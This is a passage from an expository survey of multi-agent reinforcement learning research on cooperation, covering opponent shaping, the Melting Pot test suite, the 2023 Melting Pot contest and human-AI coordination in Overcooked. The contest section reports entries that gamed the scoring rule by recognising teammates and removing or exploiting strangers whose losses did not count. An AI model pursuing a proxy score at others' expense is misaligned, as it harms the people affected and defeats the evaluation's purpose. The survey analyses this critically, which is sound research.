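The second part is positive when agent 2's next step benefits agent 1. So agent 1 has a reason to act so that agent 2 does better by cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can do that by playing tit-for-tat.

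Foerster and colleagues tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. Constant mutual defection would average −2, so the 20.8% can't reflect much actual cooperation.

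An agent can benefit from LOLA even if its partner doesn't use it. Against an ordinary learner, switching to LOLA raised an agent's average score from −1.99 to −1.28. If the partner switched too, both got −1.04. A selfish player would therefore choose LOLA, but not guilt or shared reward. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a 2022 follow-up, credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome in this game if they have the right learning rule.

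The method's weak point is that the standard version needs direct access to the partner's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two players on a grid each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up but lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour.

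LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Several later methods try to fix this. *LOQA* (2024) describes one that drops the assumption, and another that blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. Foerster and colleagues' experiments had only two players, whereas seven agents at a river would each have six partners to anticipate. Researchers have since applied opponent shaping to language models.

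### Reputation in 2026

The preprint *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) adds reputation to Harvest. Each agent forms an opinion of every agent it can see, which rises after prosocial actions and falls after antisocial ones. It then averages its opinions with those of nearby agents, a simple model of gossip. The group's combined opinion of an agent is its reputation, which affects its training reward.

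Wu and Silva chose this approach partly in response to Perolat and colleagues' 2017 results, in which peace fell as the harvest recovered. They wanted sustainable harvesting that didn't depend on agents removing one another. They report that gossip made Harvest more peaceful and more sustainable while increasing the rewards from the game itself. If this holds up, it is a better outcome than the 2017 recovery. But someone has to write different rules for each game to define which actions are prosocial.

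### Whether cooperation emerged

Papers in this field often say that cooperation "emerged". This is true of all these remedies in the weak sense that nobody programmed the individual moves. Two guilty agents, for example, began cleaning the river without anyone assigning them to it. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that agents pursuing only their own reward came to cooperate without a designer's help.

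The most natural test of cooperation uses self-interested agents, and in Harvest these agents learned to exclude others. Guilty agents cooperated because their training reward included a penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues demonstrated this in a small game where one player could press a button to send its apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, while guilty agents did, although they could only lose apples by doing so. This finding helps identify which dispositions are enough for cooperation, but it doesn't explain where they would come from.

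The influence reward has a somewhat better claim, because it doesn't mention fairness or the group. In one test, an agent could either eat apples or first free another agent from a box. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while influence-seeking agents opened it in 88% of episodes. The reward favours freeing a trapped agent because doing so greatly changes what that agent can do, and in this case it was also kind. In *Gossip Agents*, the learning algorithm finds the strategies, as Wu and Silva emphasise, but the designers set the standard for judging them.

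LOLA comes closest to the strong sense, since each agent is trained only to maximize its own reward. But its designers supplied a learning rule that accounts for the partner's next learning update, and the best results required access to the partner's parameters.

None of these remedies looks reliable enough yet to produce cooperation in an unfamiliar dilemma. Guilt suits Clean Up and envy suits Harvest, and the influence reward and reward exchange both need tuning. Newer work has made some of the assumptions more realistic, but researchers still have to fit the method to the game. The scores for inequity aversion, influence and shared reward also come from groups whose members had trained together, so they are weak evidence of how the same agents would treat a stranger.

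## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up and settle into a routine in which two clean the river and five pick apples. The five pickers may have learned only that apples keep appearing, so the group's high harvest doesn't show that they have learned to solve the dilemma. If two strangers who never clean replace the two cleaners, the apples stop growing, and the pickers have no experience of dealing with that.

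Self-play means training or testing agents only with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. A high score in self-play can mean that agents have learned to cooperate, or just that they have learned one another's habits. In image recognition, researchers guard against a similar problem by testing programs on pictures kept out of the training data. Doing the same in reinforcement learning would seem to require designing and programming a new game for every test. To reduce this work, Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot on the idea that replacing the other agents in an existing game creates a new task, since those agents are part of each agent's environment.

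### The test procedure

The Melting Pot paper sums up the procedure as "substrate + background population = scenario". The substrate is the map, objects and rules of the environment, without its inhabitants. The agents being tested are the focal population, and the background population consists of other agents that they did not meet in training. Researchers may use scenarios only for testing.

There are few restrictions on training before the test. The focal agents can practise in the substrate for as long as the researchers like, and they may see one another's rewards while they learn. In the test they lose that extra information and their networks stay fixed, but they can still react to what they see during an episode.

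The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average total reward of the focal players:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward over an episode, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. E is the average over many episodes, with players drawn at random from the two populations. Suppose four focal agents in Clean Up earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 points while three background agents earn 100 each. The score is 25, because the background agents' points don't count.

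In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the other players' customs. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. Some scenarios split the players evenly.

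Because the program draws each focal player independently, a fixed division of labour is risky. In the earlier example of seven agents with two cleaners, if four places go to focal players, there is a (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, chance that none of them is a cleaner. A group does better if its members can notice that nobody is cleaning and take over the job.

A third kind of test has no background players. The program draws one focal agent and fills every place with copies of it, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Leibo and colleagues call this universalization. Seven copies of an agent that only picks apples would run out of them, and seven copies of an agent that only cleans would never pick any. Researchers could include this test in training, so it doesn't measure how agents cope with strangers. It does help explain their failures.

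### Making the partners

The background agents, or bots, are also trained networks. Leibo and colleagues made them in three steps.

The designer first decides how the bot should behave, then chooses rewards that will produce that behaviour. The game records events, such as one player hitting another or eating an apple, and the designer can reward a bot for any of them. These rewards make the bot's task much easier than that of a focal agent, which has to learn from the image on its screen and its score in the game.

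The bots also have to work properly with agents they haven't met, so the designers trained them alongside agents likely to resemble future focal agents. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for example, bots that specialized in one move trained with agents that received the game's ordinary reward.

Finally, the designers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected it if it didn't do what they had trained it to do.

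Some behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans if another player is cleaning and otherwise eats. To make this kind of bot, the designers trained a network to pursue whichever goal they gave it, such as cleaning or eating, and switched the goals at random intervals. During the test, a short hand-written program chose the goal based on whether another player was cleaning.

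A more suspicious version of the bot cleans only if at least two others are cleaning. Two cleaners are usually most efficient, but when two focal agents go to the river, the bot joins them as a third. If one focal agent then returns to the orchard because three is too many, the bot leaves as well, since only one other agent is still cleaning. That agent can't keep the river clean enough alone. The six focal agents therefore do best if two of them keep cleaning alongside the bot, even though that is one cleaner more than necessary.

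### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues tried the procedure on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. They used three learning methods. A3C was well established, V-MPO was newer and had done very well in single-player games, and OPRE was designed for multiplayer games. Each method had a selfish version, which trained agents on their own reward, and a prosocial version, which trained them on the group's average reward. In every substrate, they trained as many agents of each type as the game had players, for a billion steps each.

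Agents often did well in self-play but badly with strangers, as in the open version of Commons Harvest, where the background agents fire often and don't harvest sustainably. The table gives the average number of apples per focal player, in groups of sixteen.

| Focal agents | Self-play | With two strangers | With six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
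| OPRE, selfish | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random moves | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Prosocial agents playing among themselves collected three to four times as many apples as selfish ones. The selfish agents stripped the orchard and did worse than agents moving at random. Two greedy strangers eliminated most of the prosocial agents' advantage, and with six strangers the prosocial agents fell behind. A group can protect its apples by hitting strangers who come too close to a patch, but the prosocial agents probably had little reason to learn this because their training partners weren't greedy.

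Leibo and colleagues explain such results by saying that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. Results from the stag hunt fit this explanation. In that game, an agent that hunts a stag gets a reward of 4 if its partner does the same and nothing if its partner hunts a hare. In self-play, prosocial OPRE agents averaged 41.6 and selfish ones 29.5. When a single agent was placed with seven hare hunters, prosocial agents scored 2.4 and selfish ones 26.4.

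Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, prosocial agents averaged around 20 in self-play. When one of them visited seven bots that almost always cooperate, it scored about 6, even though hardly any of them would exploit it. Perhaps the prosocial agents had become lazy agents, used to being rewarded for what others earned. The rules may also have hurt them, because when two players tie, the one that was hit has to leave the game.

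In Clean Up, by contrast, prosocial agents did better in self-play, averaging between 37 and 189 apples depending on the learning method, while selfish agents averaged none. When three free-riders joined four focal agents, the prosocial groups still collected between 4 and 28 apples, and the selfish groups again got none. Yet selfish OPRE agents collected 331 apples each when they joined bots that did the cleaning. These agents had clearly learned to pick apples, though they may not have learned that cleaning makes apples grow.

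The best prosocial group in Clean Up, trained with V-MPO, relied on a division of labour. Its average fell from 189 in self-play to 13.5 in the universalization test. OPRE's average fell even more sharply in *Metabolic Cycles*, a game where players have to keep two chemical reactions going at once, from 238 to 1.5.

None of the agents had learned to play *Collaborative Cooking*, yet in one version of the game a single focal agent scored between 125 and 212 when placed in a kitchen with three competent bots. An agent making random moves scored 199, so these scores evidently reflect the bots' cooking. When three focal agents shared the same kitchen with one bot, no group averaged more than 0.3.

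### Reading a normalised score

Raw returns differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. They needed reference points for this. At the lower end they used an agent that moves at random. For the upper end they trained "exploiters", A3C agents that practised directly on a test scenario for up to a billion steps and so knew the partners that everyone else was meeting for the first time. The conversion is:

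score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest returns are those of the worst and best agents in that scenario. Suppose the random agent gets 20, the exploiter gets 120 and the agent of interest gets 70. The agent of interest then scores (70 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.5. If the exploiter had learned badly and got only 60, the agent of interest would have the highest return and score 1, even though it played exactly the same way.

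In some games, exploiters failed because the bots were strong opponents and beginners had no early successes to learn from, whereas agents in self-play start against equally weak partners. In Clean Up and the open Commons Harvest, exploiters failed because they were selfish. In Commons Harvest with two strangers, they averaged 16.1 apples, well below the best prosocial group's 24.5.

A very bad random agent also distorts the scale. For example, if the random agent gets −400 and the best agent gets 100, an agent that gets 0 scores 0.8, which looks impressive. Agapiou and colleagues found this problem in *Coins*, Melting Pot's version of the Coin Game, where all the trained agents looked good on the scale but none had learned to cooperate.

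### What version 2.0 changed

Melting Pot 2.0 adds substrates and scenarios, and fully supports games in which players have different roles, each with its own view of the world and its own actions. Each agent trains for a role, and the test fills each role from the agents able to play it. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green, but berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour. One scenario places four players who prefer red among twelve who plant green, where the four do best to go along with the majority's choice.

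Other new scenarios test how agents choose partners. In *Boat Race*, two players have to row each boat, and paddling is efficient only if both do it. An agent that paddles while its partner flails loses points. In one scenario, four of the five strangers flail and one paddles. There are eight races, so the focal agent can try different partners or watch the other boats to find the one who paddles.

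Agapiou and colleagues tested the same three learning methods again and got a different ranking. In 2021, V-MPO had come first on average, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In the new experiment, a revised A3C, renamed ACB, came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from a component that adjusts for the different sizes of rewards, which only V-MPO had used in the first experiment. The 2021 ranking also came from a single training run per method and substrate, compared with three in the new experiment, so it was not strong evidence that one method works better than another with unfamiliar partners. Agapiou and colleagues present their own results only as a rough guide.

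Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average and better in Clean Up. This time they also performed best in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games, and in two versions of Commons Harvest. The stag hunt had been one of the main examples of their weakness in 2021. It is hard to tell why the results changed, because the scenarios and the training setup were both different. Still, the claim that prosocial training leaves agents open to exploitation now looks less general.

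In several games, including *Collaborative Cooking* and *Capture the Flag*, all the trained agents scored close to an agent that acted at random. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent outscored them all because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

### Earlier tests with unfamiliar partners

Testing strategies with unfamiliar partners is a much older idea than Melting Pot. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat won. Leibo and colleagues point out that success in such a tournament requires generalization, because every entrant has to play with programs that other people wrote. The partners also reflect many people's ideas, which is an advantage over bots from one laboratory. But a tournament's result depends on its entrants,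 which change each time. Melting Pot's bots stay the same, so researchers can compare a new method with an old one.

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies agents that join a team without having practised with it. Melting Pot includes such scenarios. In *King of the Hill*, two teams of four fight over an area in the middle of the map, and one focal agent may join three strangers who prefer to wait at the opposing team's base and attack players as they return to the game. The focal agent should follow them and guard whichever escape route they have left open. The teammates all want the same thing, as they usually do in ad hoc teamwork. In a social dilemma, an agent also has to work out whether a stranger wants to cooperate.

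Zero-shot coordination poses a similar problem for agents that trained separately and must coordinate the first time they meet. These agents can fail because they have learned different arbitrary conventions. If players earn points only by choosing the same colour, a group that always picks red and another that always picks blue will both do perfectly in self-play but fail when they play together. Melting Pot includes a game like this and another with free-riders and grudge-holders, so researchers can test whether agents that are good at matching conventions are also good at handling conflicts of interest.

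### How much the test can show

Designers choose the bots' behaviour according to what they think is worth testing. They also describe the behaviour that should do well in each scenario, but these descriptions can be wrong. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, the bots cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, and then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. Leibo and colleagues expected that a visitor would probably do best by cooperating until near the end. However, selfish agents earned between 33 and 52 there, while prosocial agents earned between 7 and 10. The selfish agents' low scores in self-play suggest that they mostly defected, so agents that showed little sign of reciprocity scored higher in a scenario meant to favour it. This doesn't prove that defecting was the best policy, because prosocial visitors also did badly in other scenarios of this game.

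Melting Pot is open to additions, so other researchers can contribute bots that reflect other ideas. Better learning methods should also produce better bots. The designers can also test for abilities that no existing agent has. In one version of Commons Harvest, it takes two players to defend a room of apples with two entrances, and each must trust the other to guard one entrance and leave enough apples. Nobody knew how to train agents to do this, so the designers penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so each guarded its own side and harvested it sustainably. A focal agent paired with one of these bots has a partner that behaves as if it were trustworthy.

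Another limitation is that only the partners are new. Agents can practice without limit on the map used in the test, which they couldn't do in most real situations. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, make a similar complaint about ad hoc teamwork and argue for changing the task and the partners together. That would test a finished agent more realistically. For research on cooperation, I think there is a good case for keeping the map familiar, because when an agent fails with both a new map and new partners, it may have misunderstood either the map or the partners.

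The focal per-capita return also doesn't measure how the background players fare. In the scenario where visitors meet bots that do all the cleaning, visitors score highest by eating and never helping. The total reward of all players couldn't replace this measure in every game, because in games of pure conflict that total is always zero. Leibo and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the background players' average return, and how equally they share it, alongside the main score.

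They tried this in scenarios where focal agents did not outnumber the bots, excluding games of pure conflict. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were games such as *Collaborative Cooking*, where prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful. In a game of chicken, prosocial visitors greatly increased the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial partner to exploit. An agent with a low main score may therefore still benefit the bots it plays with, which the main score does not measure.

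### Whether later papers kept the test

Researchers can use Melting Pot's games without running its test scenarios. Toledo and Prorok (2024) did this in *CoDreamer*, explaining that they were interested in cooperative performance and not in how agents deal with strangers. Their method lets agents exchange information while each learns to predict how its world will change. They trained and measured it on four of the games, including two versions of *Collaborative Cooking*. All players received the same reward, the sum of what everyone earned, which removes any conflict of interest. Their agents learned faster than the alternatives they tried. The results are useful evidence about learning from images with little data, but they don't show how agents handle social dilemmas or unfamiliar partners.

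Wang and colleagues used part of the test, training agents on six substrates and evaluating them on one scenario from each. Their method stores many different partners during training and draws from them at random, so that the learner doesn't get used to one group. It had the highest average score in all six scenarios, with 233 in Clean Up compared with 152 for the best of three rival methods. Without the stored partners, its average fell from 14.6 to 7.9 in the stag hunt and from 12.3 to 10.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. This supports the idea that training with varied partners helps agents cope with unfamiliar ones, at least in these two games.

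One scenario per game is a small sample, however. In the 2021 experiment, the same prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 28 apples in Clean Up when free-riders visited them and 355 when they visited bots that cleaned. An agent can do well in either of these scenarios and badly in the other.

These two papers don't show how common it is to drop or shorten the test. The 2023 contest did use held-out scenarios, but results reported "on Melting Pot" may come from tests with unfamiliar partners or only with the partners the agents trained with.

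## Scoring cooperation without rewarding something else

Melting Pot's main score counts only what the focal agents earn, so an agent can raise it either by cooperating with strangers or by taking things from them. Researchers comparing their own learning methods have little reason to look for ways to take things from strangers. But in autumn 2023, a public contest offered $10,000 in prizes for the highest scores, and some of the leading teams entered agents that did this.

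The contest's organisers came from Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that the contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams.

### From a definition to a number

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its own goals while promoting social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. They defined social welfare as the total reward of all players, including the strangers. But they ranked entries by focal per-capita return (the mean reward of the focal players only), averaged over the test scenarios.

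The organisers considered social welfare only when choosing scenarios, keeping to those where an agent can do well for itself and promote welfare at the same time. An agent might still do well at the strangers' expense. In *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), which announced the event, the Cooperative AI Foundation made the stronger assumption that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. If that had been true, the score would have measured cooperation indirectly.

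Entrants had to submit agents for four games. Three have already appeared here: *Clean Up* with seven players, *Allelopathic Harvest* with sixteen, and an eight-player version of *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, where a player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation. The fourth was *Territory: Rooms*, in which nine players start in separate rooms and compete for the walls. A player claims a wall by touching it or firing a claiming beam at it, and then receives rewards from it at random times. A second beam destroys walls and removes players for the rest of the episode. A removed player's walls become free for others to claim.

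The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the practice phase, teams couldn't see the 12 scenarios, but they received their agents' scores on them and could revise the agents for ten days. These scenarios made up nearly a quarter of the final test, so teams had already received feedback on that part. For the final, each team chose up to three of its entries, and the best one counted.

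The contest again used a scale from 0 to 1, according to AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted it. But here 0 was the score of the worst baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0* and 1 was the score of the best, so an entry could score below 0 or above 1. The program averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games.

### How the winning agents played

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for its agents to follow in each game, then watched how the agents performed and improved the rules. It used no learning, which AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) allowed by letting participants design agents however they liked.

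The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives the rules for all four games. In *Territory: Rooms*, every agent begins with the same fixed sequence of turns and shots of the claiming beam, so a neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence must be a stranger. Agents that meet later identify themselves by firing the claiming beam. Each player has only eight others to greet, so if an agent sees a player fire the beam more than eight times, it treats that player as a stranger.

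The agents then look for walls that are unclaimed or belong to strangers. They find the shortest route with breadth-first search, which checks every square one step away, then two steps away, and so on. They treat any square that a stranger could hit as an obstacle. A stranger has to wait between shots, and the agents attack during that delay.

In Clean Up, the agents start by lining up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest pick apples. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players have been in the water. It returns to the water when it has seen no apples for three steps. These rules divide the labour sensibly and adjust to strangers who clean.

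The agents that won the cooperation contest mostly tried to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known test of cooperation. They preferred red tokens, which stand for defecting, and collected green ones only when they couldn't see any red.

### High scores and poor company

Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of the focal agents with those of the strangers they met. Teams with high focal returns often left the strangers with low ones, and this was worst among entries with hand-written rules. In one *Territory* episode, two focal agents removed the only stranger and then shared the land peacefully. This raises their score in the contest, because they gain the stranger's walls and the stranger's losses don't count.

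A milder version occurred in a Clean Up scenario where the strangers start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got the strangers to clean, and then ate apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues don't regard this outcome as necessarily antisocial. The river does get cleaned, although the strangers do the work.

The top two teams also did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others, which Trivedi and colleagues think was probably because they had fitted their agents too closely to certain games. The second-placed team, from Xiamen University, instead blames its worst result on a serious bug. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) say that they had swapped the codes for red and blue in *Allelopathic Harvest*, one of the four games, and noticed only on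 the last day. They still came second because they did particularly well in *Clean Up* and *Territory*.

Chance probably doesn't explain the ranking. The teams stayed in the same order when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs, though the gaps between teams became much smaller.

### What the entries were good at

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer agents' abilities from their scores. The organisers had labelled each final scenario with the demands it makes on an agent, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Some of the 16 labels always occurred together, so the researchers removed the duplicates, then kept the seven demands that were associated with lower scores.

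For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ for each of seven demands and a single base chance ρ. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is the θ for that demand if the scenario makes it, and ρ if it doesn't. The prediction is therefore ρ⁷ for a scenario that makes no demands, and ρ⁶ × θ for one that demands only reciprocity, where θ is the entry's ability for reciprocity.

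The winner's best entry had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. Its predicted score is therefore about 0.29 in a scenario with no demands and 0.14 in one that requires reciprocity. An entry from another team had values of 0.811 and 0.820, which give a predicted score of about 0.23 in both scenarios, lower than the winner's in the first and higher in the second.

Higher-scoring entries generally had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams, including some that used learning, may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. This is believable for the winner, given its hand-written rules. The evidence is weaker for the others, because ρ also enters the prediction when a demand is present. Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as another possible explanation, since an agent that is simply good at navigating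 would also have a high base chance. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are rough.

### Would the organisers' remedies have worked?

One of three lessons Trivedi and colleagues drew from the contest was that hand-written policies exploit the scoring rule more than trained ones do. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't take advantage of the difference between teammates and strangers, and they hadn't planned for entries that didn't use learning.

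Excluding hand-written rules would have changed the winner, but several teams that used learning had similar aims. Qin and colleagues combined a trained network with hand-set strategies, including an opening routine in *Territory* that let their agents recognise one another. They thought players in that game should be "extremely aggressive". During training, Tess-v1 gave its agents 1 point for killing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect on strangers, but it trained its agents to cooperate because they couldn't easily tell the two apart from the image. With a few more months, a learning team might well have found a way to distinguish them.

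The organisers also thought they should have ranked teams game by game, and that more varied scenarios would have helped. The four games had equal weight in the average, but the scores had no upper limit. A team that scored 4 in *Territory* and 0.4 in each of the other games would average 1.3 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in all four, despite doing worse in three games. Ranking the teams within each game and combining the ranks would reverse the result. This ranking would probably have hurt the Xiamen team, whose agents did badly in *Allelopathic Harvest*. But teams would still have had a reason to remove strangers in *Territory*, since that would still have been a good way to come first in that game.

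Greater variety would help only if it included strangers worth cooperating with. In the four public *Territory* scenarios, the strangers are either aggressors or bots that do nothing, so an entrant who studied them would find no reason to cooperate with a stranger. The final scenarios varied the number of strangers and the mix of their behaviour, but came from the same distribution. The winner's recognition routine works against any stranger that lacks it, however else that stranger behaves. For the routine to lower an entrant's score, the organisers would have needed strangers that are more valuable alive, for example because they help defend a shared border.

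The remaining lesson, to use several measures of social welfare, addresses the problem most directly, but the choice of measures matters. Trivedi and colleagues used the total reward in their definition and mentioned two alternatives, Rawlsian welfare (the reward of the worst-off player) and Nash welfare (the product of all the rewards). The invented example below has two focal agents and one stranger, with enough land to earn 90 points.

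| | Rewards (focal, focal, stranger) | Contest score | Total | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 27,000 |
| Focal agents remove the stranger | 45, 45, 0 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The contest score rises by half when the focal agents attack. The total doesn't change, because the survivors take over the land, so the organisers' own definition of welfare would not have reflected the attack unless the attack also destroyed walls. The other two measures fall to zero.

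The strangers' average return, which the Melting Pot team proposed as an extra measure in 2021, would also reveal the attack. But this measure would penalise an agent for defending itself from an aggressor or punishing a free-rider, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed sanctioning defectors among the behaviours it wanted to see. A low return for strangers is a clear sign of antisocial play only if the strangers were harmless. Combining the measures would probably have changed the ranking, because high focal returns often went with low returns for strangers, but the organisers would have had to decide what counts as a good outcome in each scenario. They planned to apply these lessons in a successor contest for language-model agents.

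### Progress in learning methods

Trivedi and colleagues say that the success of deep reinforcement learning in the contest shows significant progress in learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. This claim has some support, since eight teams beat the best baseline in the final and several of them had trained their agents.

However, much of the improvement probably came from people's knowledge of the games. MeltingTeam rewarded its agents for cleaning the river and for planting red berries, a colour the team had chosen in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it replaced the training payoffs with 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. Tess-v1 also wrote separate rewards for each game. The baselines in *Melting Pot 2.0* came from general learning methods without such tailoring. Beating them shows that a team can get good results from reinforcement learning if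 it already knows roughly what the agents should do, but it doesn't show that the newer methods learn better.

The win by hand-written rules is stronger evidence for the same point. If people can write good rules for a game, a high score in that game is weak evidence of an ability to learn cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues argue that trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules. That is plausible, but the contest didn't test it.

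### What this means for earlier scores

Earlier Melting Pot experiments used the same main measure. Their agents had no hand-written recognition routine, and the designers weren't competing for a prize, so deliberate exploitation of this kind is unlikely. Still, a high score in those experiments doesn't establish that the agents cooperated with the strangers they met.

The contest also shows that the best baseline was a fairly low standard. A program with simple rules and a route-finder beat it on average, so an agent that scored 1 may have been far from the best possible play. Percentage gains need particular care. For example, *RPM* (Qiu, 2023) reports that agents trained with a varied set of stored policies improved by up to 818% on average in Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar agents. An agent that went from 2 points to about 18 would show a gain of that size. The percentage doesn't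 show whether 18 is a good score in that game, or whether the unfamiliar agents gained or lost.

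## Bringing people into the experiment

The unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot and in the 2023 contest were all programs. People are harder to prepare for because they learn during a game, have tastes the designer may not have considered, and may not want to play with the same partner again. Researchers have involved people in two main ways. In some studies, a person plays alongside a trained agent. In others, people play with one another while a program trained by reinforcement learning sets some of the rules, such as how to divide the proceeds.

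People can also help to check the games themselves. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) points out that a group has to coordinate how much, where and when its members cooperate, and that laboratory experiments have concentrated on how much. Clean Up involves all three. Leibo (2025) reports that groups of people succeeded in Clean Up when they could identify each other and track reputations, but failed when they were anonymous. Groups of learning agents showed the same difference, but they used a new model designed for reputation-based cooperation, so the match is weak evidence about the ordinary selfish learners of earlier experiments.

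### Self-trained agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Like Melting Pot's *Collaborative Cooking*, the game tests whether players can coordinate their actions. It isn't a social dilemma, because both players always receive the same reward.

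By 2019, agents trained in self-play had beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without training with people. Carroll and colleagues thought this had worked because those games are competitive. An agent that plans for a strong opponent loses nothing when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the person chooses badly. When players share a reward, the same kind of mistake hurts them both. In the cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points from a joint plan but gets 1 because of such a mistake.

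To find out whether data from people would help, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They then used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each situation. They trained two of these clones on separate halves of the data, one to train with and one to stand in for a person in tests. The human-aware agent first trained in self-play, then gradually switched to training with the first clone. The researchers compared it with an ordinary self-play agent and one from population-based training, where several agents train together and copies of the best replace the worst.

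In simulation, the two rivals scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the second clone. The researchers then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work with an awkward partner, which the clone couldn't do.

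The failures were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and would stand waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

These results fit the view that agents need data from people, but Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent trained with it may simply have met a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population hadn't solved the problem. But all the agents in that population had learned together, so they may have picked up much the same habits.

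### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses more varied partners and no human data in training.

1. Train 32 agents separately, each in self-play, for a billion steps. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks.
2. Save a copy of each agent every 10 million steps.
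3. Keep three copies of each: the untrained agent, the fully trained one, and the one whose reward is closest to half the final level. This gives 96 partners.
4. Freeze the partners, so that they no longer learn.
5. Train a new agent, drawing a partner at random for each episode and updating only the new agent.

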